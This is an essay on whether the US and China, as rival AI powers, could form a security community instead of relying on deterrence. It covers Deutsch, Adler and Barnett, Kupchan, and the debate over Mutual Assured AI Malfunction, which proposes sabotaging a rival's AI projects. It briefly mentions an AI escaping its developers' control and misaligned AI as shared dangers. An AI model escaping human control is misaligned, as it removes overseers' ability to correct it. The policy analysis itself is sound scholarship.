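# Could rival AI powers form a security community instead of relying on managed deterrence?

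## What a security community is and how it differs from deterrence

A security community is a group of states that dependably expect to settle their disputes without war and do not prepare to fight one another. The United States and Canada are the textbook example. They share some 5,000 miles of border and have quarrelled over fisheries, tariffs, boundary waters and the Alaskan panhandle, but for well over a century neither has kept an army facing the other. The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided war with each other for more than forty years, but both planned for it throughout. Each built a nuclear arsenal with the other as its main target, and both kept large forces ready on either side of a divided Germany. Although the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 and the arms treaties that followed made an accidental war less likely, both general staffs continued to expect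 that a war might come.

In managed deterrence, rivals keep the threat of force and use rules and communication channels to stop it from leading to war, as the Soviet Union and the United States did. This can last for decades, but both sides have to keep preparing for the war they hope to avoid, and a single failure would mean war no matter how long deterrence had worked before.

The United States and China, the leading powers in artificial intelligence, could in principle form a security community or rely on deterrence. Companies in both countries build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They train and run these models on compute, meaning advanced chips and the data centres that house them. Both governments regard a lead in AI as a source of military and economic power, so each has reason to fear the other getting ahead.

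### Deutsch's definition and conditions

The original definition of a security community, quoted in Adler and Barnett's *Security Communities* (1998), is a group of people so integrated that there is "real assurance" that its members "will not fight each other physically" and will settle their disputes in some other way. Richard Van Wagenen coined the term in the early 1950s. He, the political scientist Karl Deutsch and six colleagues gave it its first full treatment in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957). They studied historical cases to find the conditions for lasting peace, then asked how far the countries around the North Atlantic met them. Adler and Barnett's book revived the idea after decades of neglect.

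For Deutsch, two peoples form a security community once they neither fear a war with each other nor arm for one, however recently that became true. Time only helps to consolidate the community. Forty years without a war, as between the United States and the Soviet Union, are therefore not enough by themselves to show that two countries have formed one.

Deutsch's group distinguished two kinds of security community. In an amalgamated one, independent units merge under a common government, as the American states did. In a pluralistic one, the members remain separate sovereign states, as the United States and Canada do. The group concluded that the pluralistic kind was easier to attain and preserve, and the more promising way to end war over large areas. Only this kind is relevant to the AI powers, since nobody proposes merging the United States with China.

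An essay on E-IR, an online international relations publication, lists the three conditions Deutsch's group set for a pluralistic security community. The members' major values must be compatible, at least those that affect political decisions. Their governments must be able to respond to each other's needs, messages and actions quickly, adequately and without violence. Members must also be able to predict each other's behaviour.

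Some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. Nuclear rivals also want to be predictable to each other, because surprises are dangerous, and hotlines let them answer each other's messages quickly. A well-run deterrent relationship can therefore provide some predictability and even some responsiveness, though Deutsch meant responsiveness to each other's needs as well as to alarms. Compatible values are harder to achieve, and hotlines do not create them.

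Deutsch thought security communities develop through contact between societies. He expected trade, migration, tourism, student exchanges, post and telephone calls to build a "we-feeling" among ordinary people as well as elites. As evidence, he looked for traffic between two societies growing faster than traffic within each. Adler and Barnett admire his ambition but object that counting transactions leaves out the social relations that grow up around them, and that he paid too little attention to international organisations, political leaders and state power. The objection seems fair, since trade can grow for years between two countries even as their governments trust each other less.

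### Adler and Barnett's model

Adler and Barnett define a pluralistic security community as a transnational region of sovereign states whose people maintain "dependable expectations of peaceful change". By peaceful change they mean that nobody expects or prepares for organised violence as a way of settling disputes between members. Members can still compete, sometimes hard, and they need not be neighbours. Adler and Barnett count Australia as part of the Western security community, though it is thousands of miles from the community's core, and they think the relationship between the United States and Israel might qualify.

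In this account, a security community depends heavily on what its members believe about one another. When France left NATO's integrated command and insisted on its own nuclear force, its allies did not see the French bomb as a threat to their survival. Although the physics was the same, those governments worried a good deal about a possible Iraqi or Iranian bomb because they judged its owner differently.

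The model that explains how states get to this point has three layers, which Adler and Barnett call tiers.

Precipitating conditions, at the bottom, are the events that make governments turn towards each other and try to coordinate. They can include a new technology, a shift in population, the economy or the natural environment, an external threat, or a new way of seeing the world. Adler and Barnett don't expect these first encounters to produce trust, but the encounters matter because they lead to more. Because many different triggers can start the process, communities that look alike in the end may have begun quite differently.

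Relations change in the middle tier, which has two sides that affect each other. One is the setting in which states act, which consists of power and knowledge. A strong state can push weaker ones to keep to a common line, protect them, and pay some of their costs. It can also attract them. Adler and Barnett remark that the countries of the former Eastern bloc invited themselves to the "Club of Europe". Knowledge here means shared understandings of what counts as legitimate conduct, above all in a conflict. Liberal democracy is the best-known set of such understandings, though Adler and Barnett leave open whether another set would work.

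On the other side are the things states and societies do with each other: transactions, organisations and social learning. Transactions include sales of goods as well as political, technological and purely symbolic exchanges. Organisations set rules, monitor compliance and punish breaches, so governments can cooperate before they trust each other. Officials also use them to find out how their counterparts see things. Social learning is the most ambitious of the three ideas. A government learns, in Adler and Barnett's sense, when it changes its mind about what the other side is and what it wants. A government that signs an arms limit because racing has become too expensive has merely adapted, since it is pursuing the same end by cheaper means.

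The two sides reinforce each other. An organisation brings officials together more often, the meetings spread common rules, the rules change what each government considers normal, and a powerful member supports the result. But the process relies on a core state, or a coalition of states, to provide leadership and protection. Two rival great powers of similar strength, each with its own allies, cannot easily do this for each other and would have to do it jointly.

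The top tier consists of mutual trust and collective identity. For Adler and Barnett, trust means believing despite uncertainty, so a state that could watch everything its rival did would not need it. Collective identity means that people care what happens to the other people and see themselves and those others as one group, distinct from outsiders. Some trust has to come before collective identity, which then deepens trust. Adler and Barnett treat both as necessary for dependable expectations of peace.

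Sean Shore's chapter in Adler and Barnett's volume describes an exception to that order of events. Shore found that the United States and Canada stopped defending their border in the 1870s mainly to save money and for reasons of domestic politics. Trust grew out of leaving the border undefended, and a shared identity followed decades later. An undefended border can therefore be a cause of community as well as a sign of it. This finding is encouraging for rivals who distrust each other, although both governments had reasons for disarming that few rivals share. Canada could leave Britain to pay for its defence, and Americans had long disliked big peacetime armies.

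### Phases and their signs

Adler and Barnett divide the development of a security community into three phases, each with signs an outsider could observe. They offer the phases as a thinking aid and do not claim that every community must pass through them.

In the nascent phase, governments want more security or cheaper trade and are not trying to build a community. They send delegations to find out how much cooperation the other side will accept. Because they do not trust each other, they set up third-party organisations to check whether everyone is honouring the agreement. If a common enemy brought them together, the result may be almost indistinguishable from an alliance. An observer would see new talks, charters and inspection arrangements, and perhaps the first changes in troop deployments and military spending.

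In the ascendant phase, contact between the two sides increases and they become less suspicious of each other. Their governments begin to share intelligence and to buy weapons on the assumption that the other side's forces will complement their own. The most telling sign is that the bodies they created to verify agreements start to matter less, and some of them close. Governments that still need more inspectors every year have not reached this phase, even if their summits are cordial.

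In a mature security community, members find it hard to think of war among themselves even as an option. Border guards look for smugglers, not invading armies, and military planners leave fellow members out of their worst-case scenarios. Members make decisions by consensus and largely agree on who threatens them, and their leaders describe what the group stands for in similar terms. A community with these features is loosely coupled. In a tightly coupled one, members also merge parts of their armed forces, let each other's citizens move freely, coordinate against internal threats and share some powers of government. Two AI powers would need only a loosely coupled community to stop fearing war with each other.

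The contacts and beliefs that build a security community can also destroy it, and the loss of mutual trust is the most serious warning sign.

War plans are the most tempting of these signs and the easiest to misread. The US Army War College regularly exercised Plan Red, for a war with Britain and Canada, from 1905 to 1940. As late as 1926, a Canadian colonel, James "Buster" Brown, was working on Defence Scheme No. 1, against an American invasion. By then, civilian leaders on both sides thought such a war far-fetched. Shore accepts a military historian's explanation that the American planners needed practice, and that only a war with Britain gave them a North Atlantic problem that called for a maximum effort. He prefers to look at forts, regiments and their funding, because a neighbour can see these preparations and draw conclusions from them. By that measure, the border had become quiet in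 the mid-1870s, when Congress stopped paying for fortifications along it.

Shore's distinction has become useful again. AFP's *Canada military models response to US invasion* (2026) relays a January 2026 Globe and Mail report that the Canadian military had modeled how it might respond to an American attack. President Donald Trump had repeatedly called Canada the 51st state. The officials cited in the report estimated that American forces could overcome Canadian positions in as little as two days, after which resistance would consist of ambushes and hit-and-run attacks. They described the work as a theoretical framework, not an operational plan. Bloomberg's *Canada Military Has Modeled Hypothetical US Invasion* (2026) adds that they considered an invasion highly unlikely, and that The Economist had reported Canadian military discussions of worst-case scenarios.

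Even in the textbook example, the United States and Canada, security community is a matter of degree. Little has changed on Shore's measure, since no one reported troops moving to the border. But Adler and Barnett list a fellow member's absence from worst-case scenarios as one mark of maturity, and Canada's planners appear to have put the United States back into theirs.

### A scale from deterrence to community

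Scholars have named several conditions between armed rivalry and community. Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) describes a range that runs from balance of power and hegemony, through contingent cooperation and rapprochement, to security community, and then to federal union and the unitary state. Three other ideas help describe the part of this range that concerns rivals.

In 1982, the American political scientist Robert Jervis described security regimes, in which rivals follow agreed rules of restraint out of self-interest while still regarding war between them as possible. Each side holds back, even against its short-term interests, because it expects the other to do the same, not only because it fears retaliation. His main example was the Concert of Europe after 1815.

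The Danish scholar Ole Wæver argues in his chapter of Adler and Barnett's volume that "security community" is a misleading name for what Deutsch described. Deutsch required only that members not expect war with one another. Wæver therefore calls it a non-war community, whose members may still treat other matters as security questions. In the 1990s, Western European states no longer feared war with one another, but their politicians were describing migration, the economy and the environment in security terms. Wæver thought this was dangerous because a government feels free to override ordinary rules once it has declared something a security problem. In his account, Western Europe had become peaceful largely through the opposite process, as security concerns gave way to other business. This is worrying for AI, which both Washington and Beijing already class as a security matter.

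In his 1978 book *Stable Peace*, the economist and peace researcher Kenneth Boulding used "stable peace" to mean a condition in which war is so unlikely that it does not enter into anyone's calculations.

These ideas can be put in order if each level has a test, although nobody designed them as a single scale and the upper ones overlap.

| Relationship | What keeps the peace | Test for having reached it |
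| --- | --- | --- |
| Managed deterrence | Fear of what war would cost, with rules and channels to prevent accidents | Do both sides use those rules and channels when a crisis comes? |
| Security regime (Jervis) | Restraint that each side expects the other to return | Does each side pass up gains that the other could not have punished it for taking? |
| Non-war community (Wæver) | A settled expectation that disputes will not end in war | Have both sides stopped spending money and posting forces against each other? |
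| Stable peace (Boulding) | War has dropped out of the reckoning | In a bad quarrel, can officials on both sides leave war out of their thinking altogether? |
| Security community in the full sense of Adler and Barnett | Mutual trust and a common identity | Do the members trust without checking, and count each other as part of "us"? |

The Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis qualifies as managed deterrence, and in some periods perhaps as a security regime. Recent proposals for states to deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects belong on the lowest step. The United States and Canada were on the top step for most of the twentieth century, but since January 2026 it has been harder to say that they pass Boulding's test.

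Outside observers can't easily tell the bottom two steps apart. A government that forgoes an advantage may be following a rule or may simply fear the consequences, and its own officials may disagree about which. It is much easier to check whether states have reached a non-war community, because outsiders can observe budgets and garrisons.

In a chapter of Adler and Barnett's volume, Guadalupe Gonzalez and Stephan Haggard agree with Deutsch that the United States and Mexico became a security community in the early 1940s. Force is no longer a means of settling their disputes. But trust has stayed weak and the two countries have little common identity, so the relationship fails Adler and Barnett's stricter definition. Rival AI powers would meet Deutsch's definition if they dependably stopped expecting war with each other and arming for it, even if they disliked each other. On Adler and Barnett's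 terms, such a peace would lack its foundations of trust and common identity. The Mexican case counts against them, since that peace has lasted for some eighty years without much affection, though the countries are so unequal that a war would have made little sense for the weaker one.

### The realist objection

Realists explain world politics by the distribution of power among states that have no authority above them. They think states should always expect war, even though it is not constant. They attribute peace to a balance of power, an alliance, a dominant state or deterrence, and consider it temporary. What Deutsch called community would then be a by-product of these conditions. On this view, Western Europeans stopped fighting each other because they feared the Soviet Union and had American protection, and Canada is at peace with the United States because it could never hope to defeat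 it.

Adler and Barnett's volume fairly presents the views of those who doubt the idea of a security community. Stephen Walt considers shared identity a "weak reed" for forecasting, because loyalties shift quickly and family quarrels are often the most bitter. Hedley Bull, writing during the Cold War, called the idea of a West European security community "mere wishful thinking" if it meant that war there could not happen again. After the Cold War, John Mearsheimer went further and predicted that Europe would return to the insecurity of the interwar years.

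Constructivists reply that states' interests and identities take shape through their dealings with one another, but they concede much to the realists. Wæver accepts that the origins of peace in Western Europe cannot settle the argument, because the Soviet threat, nuclear weapons, democracy and trade all changed at about the same time and so many explanations fit. But he argues that the causes that start a peace need not be the ones that sustain it. A common enemy may bring states together, and habits, institutions and a sense of belonging may then keep them at peace. Kupchan reaches a similar position from his own cases, in which strategic necessity and the need to adjust to unfavourable shifts in power start reconciliation, and stable peace comes at the end of the process.

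Events since 1991 favour this reply, though not decisively. After the Soviet Union dissolved, the states of Western Europe did not go back to arming against each other. But American troops and NATO stayed, so a realist can answer that the Soviet threat was only one of two things keeping the peace, and the other remained.

Shore tests the objection on Canada, where it ought to be strongest. If fear kept the Canadians quiet, they should have avoided provoking the Americans and expressed their fear in private. Instead, they contested the American claim to the Alaskan panhandle in 1903 and were furious when they lost. In secret testimony on imperial defence in London in 1880, the prime minister, Sir John A. Macdonald, said that the danger of war was "annually decreasing" and attributed this to improving feeling between the two peoples. This is better evidence than a speech, since Macdonald had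 no American audience to flatter. Shore also points to the First World War, when Canada sent nearly half a million soldiers and nearly all its heavy artillery to Europe while the United States was still neutral. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Macdonald himself believed that the Americans could go more or less where they pleased in Canada. If Canada could not defend itself anyway, it gave up little by sending its army abroad.

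The objection holds only for how this kind of peace begins. If it usually starts under pressure from a common enemy, a dominant power or strategic need, the United States and China lack the most familiar starting points. No third state threatens them both, and neither is strong enough to impose an order on the other.

### The conditions for the AI rivals

For Washington and Beijing, the first condition to look for is a precipitating one, most obviously a danger from AI itself that both would have to fear. The transactions that might bind them involve chips, minerals and AI models. The organisations would be official channels and shared institutions, relying on transparency and verification until some trust exists. The two countries would also need compatible values, mutual trust and at least some common identity, the conditions that Deutsch and his successors emphasised most. The last condition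 is a distribution of power steady enough for a bargain to hold, but AI may be shifting that power quickly, and the two governments remain at odds over Taiwan.

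## Deterrence by threatened sabotage of AI projects

The best-known plan for keeping the peace between AI powers that do not trust each other is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March, because they were worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

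### The premises

MAIM is based on the fear that one state will gain a decisive lead in AI. A state with sole use of superhuman AI researchers could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way to neutralise their nuclear forces. Promises of peaceful use would do little to reassure rivals. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) remarks that Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes. Both rivals and allies would also be in danger if the leading state lost control of its AI.

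They worry most that such a lead would come from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously and each generation designs the next. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* objected in April 2025 that a large gap might never open, because China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal what it failed to build. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

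MAIM also requires that rivals can detect such a project early and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think both are feasible for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a lab in a race would rather spend on getting ahead.

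If all this is true and both governments know it, each holds back, because neither gains much from a bid that the other will wreck. Hendrycks and colleagues meant this as both a forecast and advice. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* usefully separates the two claims, since such a standoff could be likely without being desirable.

### The ladder of responses

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses, from espionage through covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres are a last resort, and escalation beyond that would mean a wider war. The milder attacks also serve as warnings, since a government that suffers one learns that its rival finds some activity intolerable and can stop before anything worse happens.

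Without further measures, each state would decide for itself when to sabotage a rival's project, so the proposal includes steps to make deterrence more stable. Governments would tell each other which projects they regard as intolerable and how they might respond. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections and other verification would help distinguish a bid for dominance from a data centre that only runs chatbots. States would also refrain from hardening their AI projects against attack, even though this would leave one of their most valuable industries exposed. This has a Cold War precedent in the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their missile defences, which left each vulnerable to the other's retaliation.

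### How good the watching has to be

A small example with invented numbers shows what the threat must achieve. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to the state that makes it, a sabotaged bid leaves that state 4 worse off, and holding back is worth 0. Let *d* be the chance that the rival detects the bid in time, *s* the chance that sabotage then works, and *p* = *d* × *s* the combined chance. The expected value of racing is

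10(1 − *p*) − 4*p* = 10 − 14*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 10/14, or about 71%. A rival that would stop the bid three times in five, which sounds formidable, would not deter it.

Even if sabotage always worked, the rival would have to detect more than 71% of bids in time. The required detection rate rises to 79% if sabotage works 90% of the time, and to 89% if it works 80% of the time. Detection and disruption count equally in the formula, but detection matters more in practice. A state whose first attempt at sabotage fails can try again or escalate, but it cannot respond to a bid it has not noticed, and the racing state has a strong incentive to hide its bid.

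The threshold also moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Case | Success | Sabotaged bid | Holding back | Combined chance needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 10 | −4 | 0 | 71% |
| A much larger prize | 100 | −4 | 0 | 96% |
| Sabotage leaves the racer no worse off than giving up | 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Sabotage carries a serious risk of war | 10 | −40 | 0 | 20% |
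| The rival may be racing in secret, and racing would remove that danger | 10 | −4 | −2 | 86% |

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the more decisive a lead in AI would be, the more reason rivals have to stop it, but the more certain they must be that sabotage would succeed before the threat deters anyone. If sabotage could lead to war, the threat can deter with a much lower chance of success, though the saboteur would also risk war and might not act. Poor observation also weakens deterrence, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing has less reason to hold back.

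False alarms also complicate deterrence. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance in any year that a rival is making a bid, and that intelligence agencies catch nine real bids in ten but also raise the alarm in one harmless year out of ten. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. They could catch more bids by becoming more suspicious, but they would also raise more false alarms. A government also has less reason to behave well if it expects sabotage anyway.

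### Whether a rival could see a bid in time

Jason Ross Arnold's criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) centres on the difficulty of observing rivals' progress. He argues that compute, chips and data centres, which outsiders can count, are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence, because better algorithms or training methods can matter as much. He cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 that cost much less than comparable American ones and seems to have taken Washington by surprise. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and in many labs at once. Spying also creates a risk of theft, since an agent who can judge how near a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal the means of getting there.

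In Arnold's examples, American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing, when the chips were for a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a new model architecture until it was too late to respond. Since each government would know that the other might misread it, each could come to think it should strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race to superintelligence dangerous even without MAIM, and that MAIM's transparency measures would reduce the danger. This answers only part of the objection. Governments might panic over a misread satellite image without MAIM, but under MAIM they would prepare to act on such evidence, which makes a mistake more harmful. The threat of sabotage also gives the watched state a new reason to hide what it is doing. Arnold expects that state to spread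 disinformation that understates its progress.

Critics also doubt that anyone could define what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI risk, argued that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before a rival could respond.

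Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line, and define it as fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI only assists. They say most projections allow months or years between its start and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

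The grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would know at once that it had gone down, and only the size of the response would be ambiguous. With AI research, a rival may be unsure whether anything has happened at all. The red line has also become harder to see since 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress are arguably visible already, because coding agents now do so much of the engineering work in AI. If AI moves gradually from assistance to autonomy, a foreign intelligence service will struggle to name the day it crossed the line.

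MAIM may also become less stable over time. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, which they count in its favour. But they warn that better defences could one day make covert sabotage and cyberattacks useless, leaving only the threat of missiles. They think deterrence that relied on that threat alone would be dangerously unstable.

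### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, were early critics of the nuclear analogy. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War balance was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM is a standing plan to strike first.

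Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of the differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence but deny that they matter. They argue that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it needs neither forces that survive a first strike nor proof of who carried out an attack, since an anonymous saboteur can still stop a project. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions never fully held. This explains why MAIM could work without some of the features that Wildeford and Delaney say made nuclear deterrence work, such as clear attribution and assured retaliation. I don't think it answers Mazarr's point about what a frightened government will be tempted to do in a crisis.

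Their model for pre-emption is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities, and to pressure Tehran into negotiating the programme away, had not succeeded by November 2026. Unlike China and the United States, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

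The RAND critics also argued that giving up a superintelligence project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, since it loses the project either way. This is the case in the third row of the table, where no threat short of certain sabotage deters. Abecassis made a similar point. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also do not believe that a government expecting so strong a response would go ahead. Their answer is reasonable about slowing a rival, but a state that hardens its data centres and carries on is also the one most likely to end up in a war.

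It is unclear whether China, for example, would dare to begin sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks to show that vague threats work. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same threat. If the threat works, it may well deter the sabotage on which MAIM relies.

Delaney later estimated the chances for the whole argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the likely saboteur:

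- He gives about 70% to China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. His doubts are that many influential people in China do not expect today's methods to lead there, and that nuclear forces might survive even a superintelligent opponent.
- If China did expect this, he gives about 60% to attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Beijing might fear escalation, or trust itself to catch up.
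- If the attacks came, he gives about 60% to the United States backing down. Hawks might prevail in Washington, or American companies might carry on in hardened sites.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives roughly 25%. The figure is one analyst's judgment, and Delaney notes that the premises affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate. His second premise requires attacks that cause real delay, so the estimate leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters would most like, in which the threat alone is enough to deter.

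Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They make an exception for a rival plainly on the verge of a decisive advantage, comparing this case to the risks the United States ran in the Cuban missile crisis. If they are right, the threat is least believable early on, when there would be time for sabotage and negotiation, and becomes more believable as that time runs out.

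### Resilience as an alternative

Several RAND researchers would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. The United States would also closely track foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse and protect its own AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem and ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

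This contradicts MAIM on a practical point. Mazarr sees hardening a data centre as stabilising, while Hendrycks and Khoja think it may be a sign that the owner is preparing a bid for dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with many advantages taking years to become usable, so that no single moment would tempt anyone to strike. He concedes that this could change if a single profound threshold appeared. States would then be most tempted to break a promise not to attack at the time when it mattered most.

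### Whether deterrence can lead to community

Even if MAIM worked as intended and neither government made a bid for dominance, the two countries would fail Deutsch's test for a security community. Each would still have plans to attack the other's AI industry, people and software ready to carry them out, and data centres sited with the other's missiles in mind. MAIM would also be more intrusive than nuclear deterrence in one respect, because research that one country regards as legitimate could be the other's grounds for an attack. Under MAD, each superpower could leave the other's laboratories alone as long as nobody launched anything.

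Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually give way to détente rather than last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". They reason that wary governments will not accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop violations, and will not open their data centres to inspectors without a strong motive, which the fear of sabotage provides. Inspections could then replace some spying, and the two sides would have time to get used to dealing with each other.

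Game theorists disagree about how much cooperation to expect. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In a single round, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both choose sabotage. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of striking first all made the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear once the model included dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI. By contrast, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. As in the small example above, the result depends on the payoffs, and nobody knows what payoffs the two governments have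 in mind.

Even a successful agreement might not produce trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a safety pact could work without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would be closer to a security regime than to a security community.

One argument against MAIM is that it would entrench hostility. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues foresaw a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's AI work with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Every implant that a government found in its data centres would confirm its worst suspicions about its rival. Restraint would reveal very little, because a state that holds back under threat of sabotage may have peaceful intentions or may merely be afraid. In Adler and Barnett's terms, the two governments would adapt to each other without learning anything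 new about what the other wants.

The nuclear record offers only modest support for the optimistic view that deterrence can lead to trust. Deterrence between Washington and Moscow did lead to treaties and inspections, but New START, the last treaty limiting their strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed states are now investing in deterrence rather than cooperation, though it sees more promise in agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. The time that deterrence provides can evidently run out before rivals use it to build trust.

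MAIM seems more likely to gain time than to build trust, and inspections would be its most useful result. Adler and Barnett would look for those inspections to matter less over time. Hendrycks and Khoja's plan includes no such stage. Verification would supplement espionage and sabotage, and the two sides would still enforce their agreements by threatening to disable a violator's AI.

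## How earlier rivals came to rule out war

If Washington and Beijing deterred each other by threatening sabotage, each would keep standing plans to attack the other's AI industry. Other rivals have given up their war plans without one conquering the other. Charles Kupchan, a political scientist who served on the US National Security Council under President Clinton, compared twenty cases in which lasting peace formed or broke down, from the Swiss cantons of 1291 to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). He found that peace tended to develop through the same steps.

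### Kupchan's sequence

In Kupchan's account, peace usually starts when a state has more enemies than it can handle and gives way to one of them on something that matters. Kupchan calls this unilateral accommodation. The concession has to leave the state open to exploitation, because any government can make a gesture that risks little. Pulling troops out of a disputed area, destroying fortifications or giving up territory would qualify, since these acts involve a large sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Each is a costly signal, an act of restraint that is evidence of a state's intentions because a hostile state would find it too damaging to fake. If the other side takes the concession and gives nothing back, the rivalry continues.

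If the other side answers with a concession of its own, the two can move on to reciprocal restraint, in which each expects the other to give as well as take. They often postpone their worst disputes, and they look for ways to make unequal power less frightening. Kupchan describes how an Iroquois tribe with a grievance it could not settle would stay away from the Grand Council, sometimes for a year or two, until the dispute had cooled. Senegal gave Gambia many more seats in their joint parliament than its size justified, but their confederation still collapsed after seven years.

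Diplomats do most of this work, often in secret. The wider public becomes involved in the third stage, social integration, when officials meet routinely, firms trade and invest more, and people travel and study in the other country. Groups that profit from the new relationship begin to lobby for it. In the last stage, politicians and writers begin to describe the former enemy as a partner or even family, and war with it comes to seem absurd.

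The stronger side usually makes the opening concession, even though weak states are normally the ones that give in. Kupchan's plausible explanation is that a strong state can survive being cheated, and its rival can see that it had a choice. The same offer from a weak state would look like surrender. A change of leader often helps too. Indonesia ended its confrontation with Malaysia only after General Suharto replaced President Sukarno.

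Kupchan regards two background conditions as necessary. The first is compatible social orders, so that closer contact does not threaten the ruling groups in either country. A landed aristocracy, for instance, has good reason to block integration with an egalitarian neighbour. The second is some cultural common ground, by which he means ethnicity, race and religion. Language seems to matter much less. A third condition, legal or customary limits on rulers' power at home, helps but is not essential.

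Kupchan defines "security community" a little more narrowly than Deutsch. He calls it rapprochement when rivals stop seeing each other as a threat and expect to coexist peacefully, and he keeps "security community" for states that also share rules and a sense of "we". Under Deutsch's definition, a completed rapprochement would normally already be a security community.

### Whether trade or democracy has to come first

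Kupchan found that in many of his cases peace advanced while commercial integration declined, and he concluded that governments have to settle their grievances before trade can help. Trade then helps when it creates lobbies for good relations. He argues that even the European Coal and Steel Community fits this pattern, since politicians forced it on French and German companies that hated it.

In a roundtable on Kupchan's book (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*), the reviewer Greg Anderson objects that Jean Monnet, the architect of European integration, saw economic ties as the way to build political ones. Anderson and another reviewer, Seva Gunitsky, also think that Kupchan neglects the United States, whose aid, troops and alliance made it safe for France to be generous to Germany. This second objection barely supports the theory that trade brings peace,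 because American protection was also a matter of power and politics. But it does weaken Kupchan's sequence, because in Western Europe an outside protector supplied much of the safety that the first concessions were supposed to create. No state is strong enough to do the same for the United States and China.

Kupchan also denies that peace requires democracy. He argues that it depends on whether a government can show restraint abroad, and his examples include repressive governments that did. Suharto's regime in Indonesia, for instance, made peace with Malaysia despite killing hundreds of thousands of people at home. Kupchan grants that democracies have advantages. Their open debates let a rival judge their intentions, and their leaders face audience costs, meaning they are punished at home for breaking public promises. But he cites Jessica Weeks's finding that most authoritarian leaders depend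 on elites who can punish them in much the same way.

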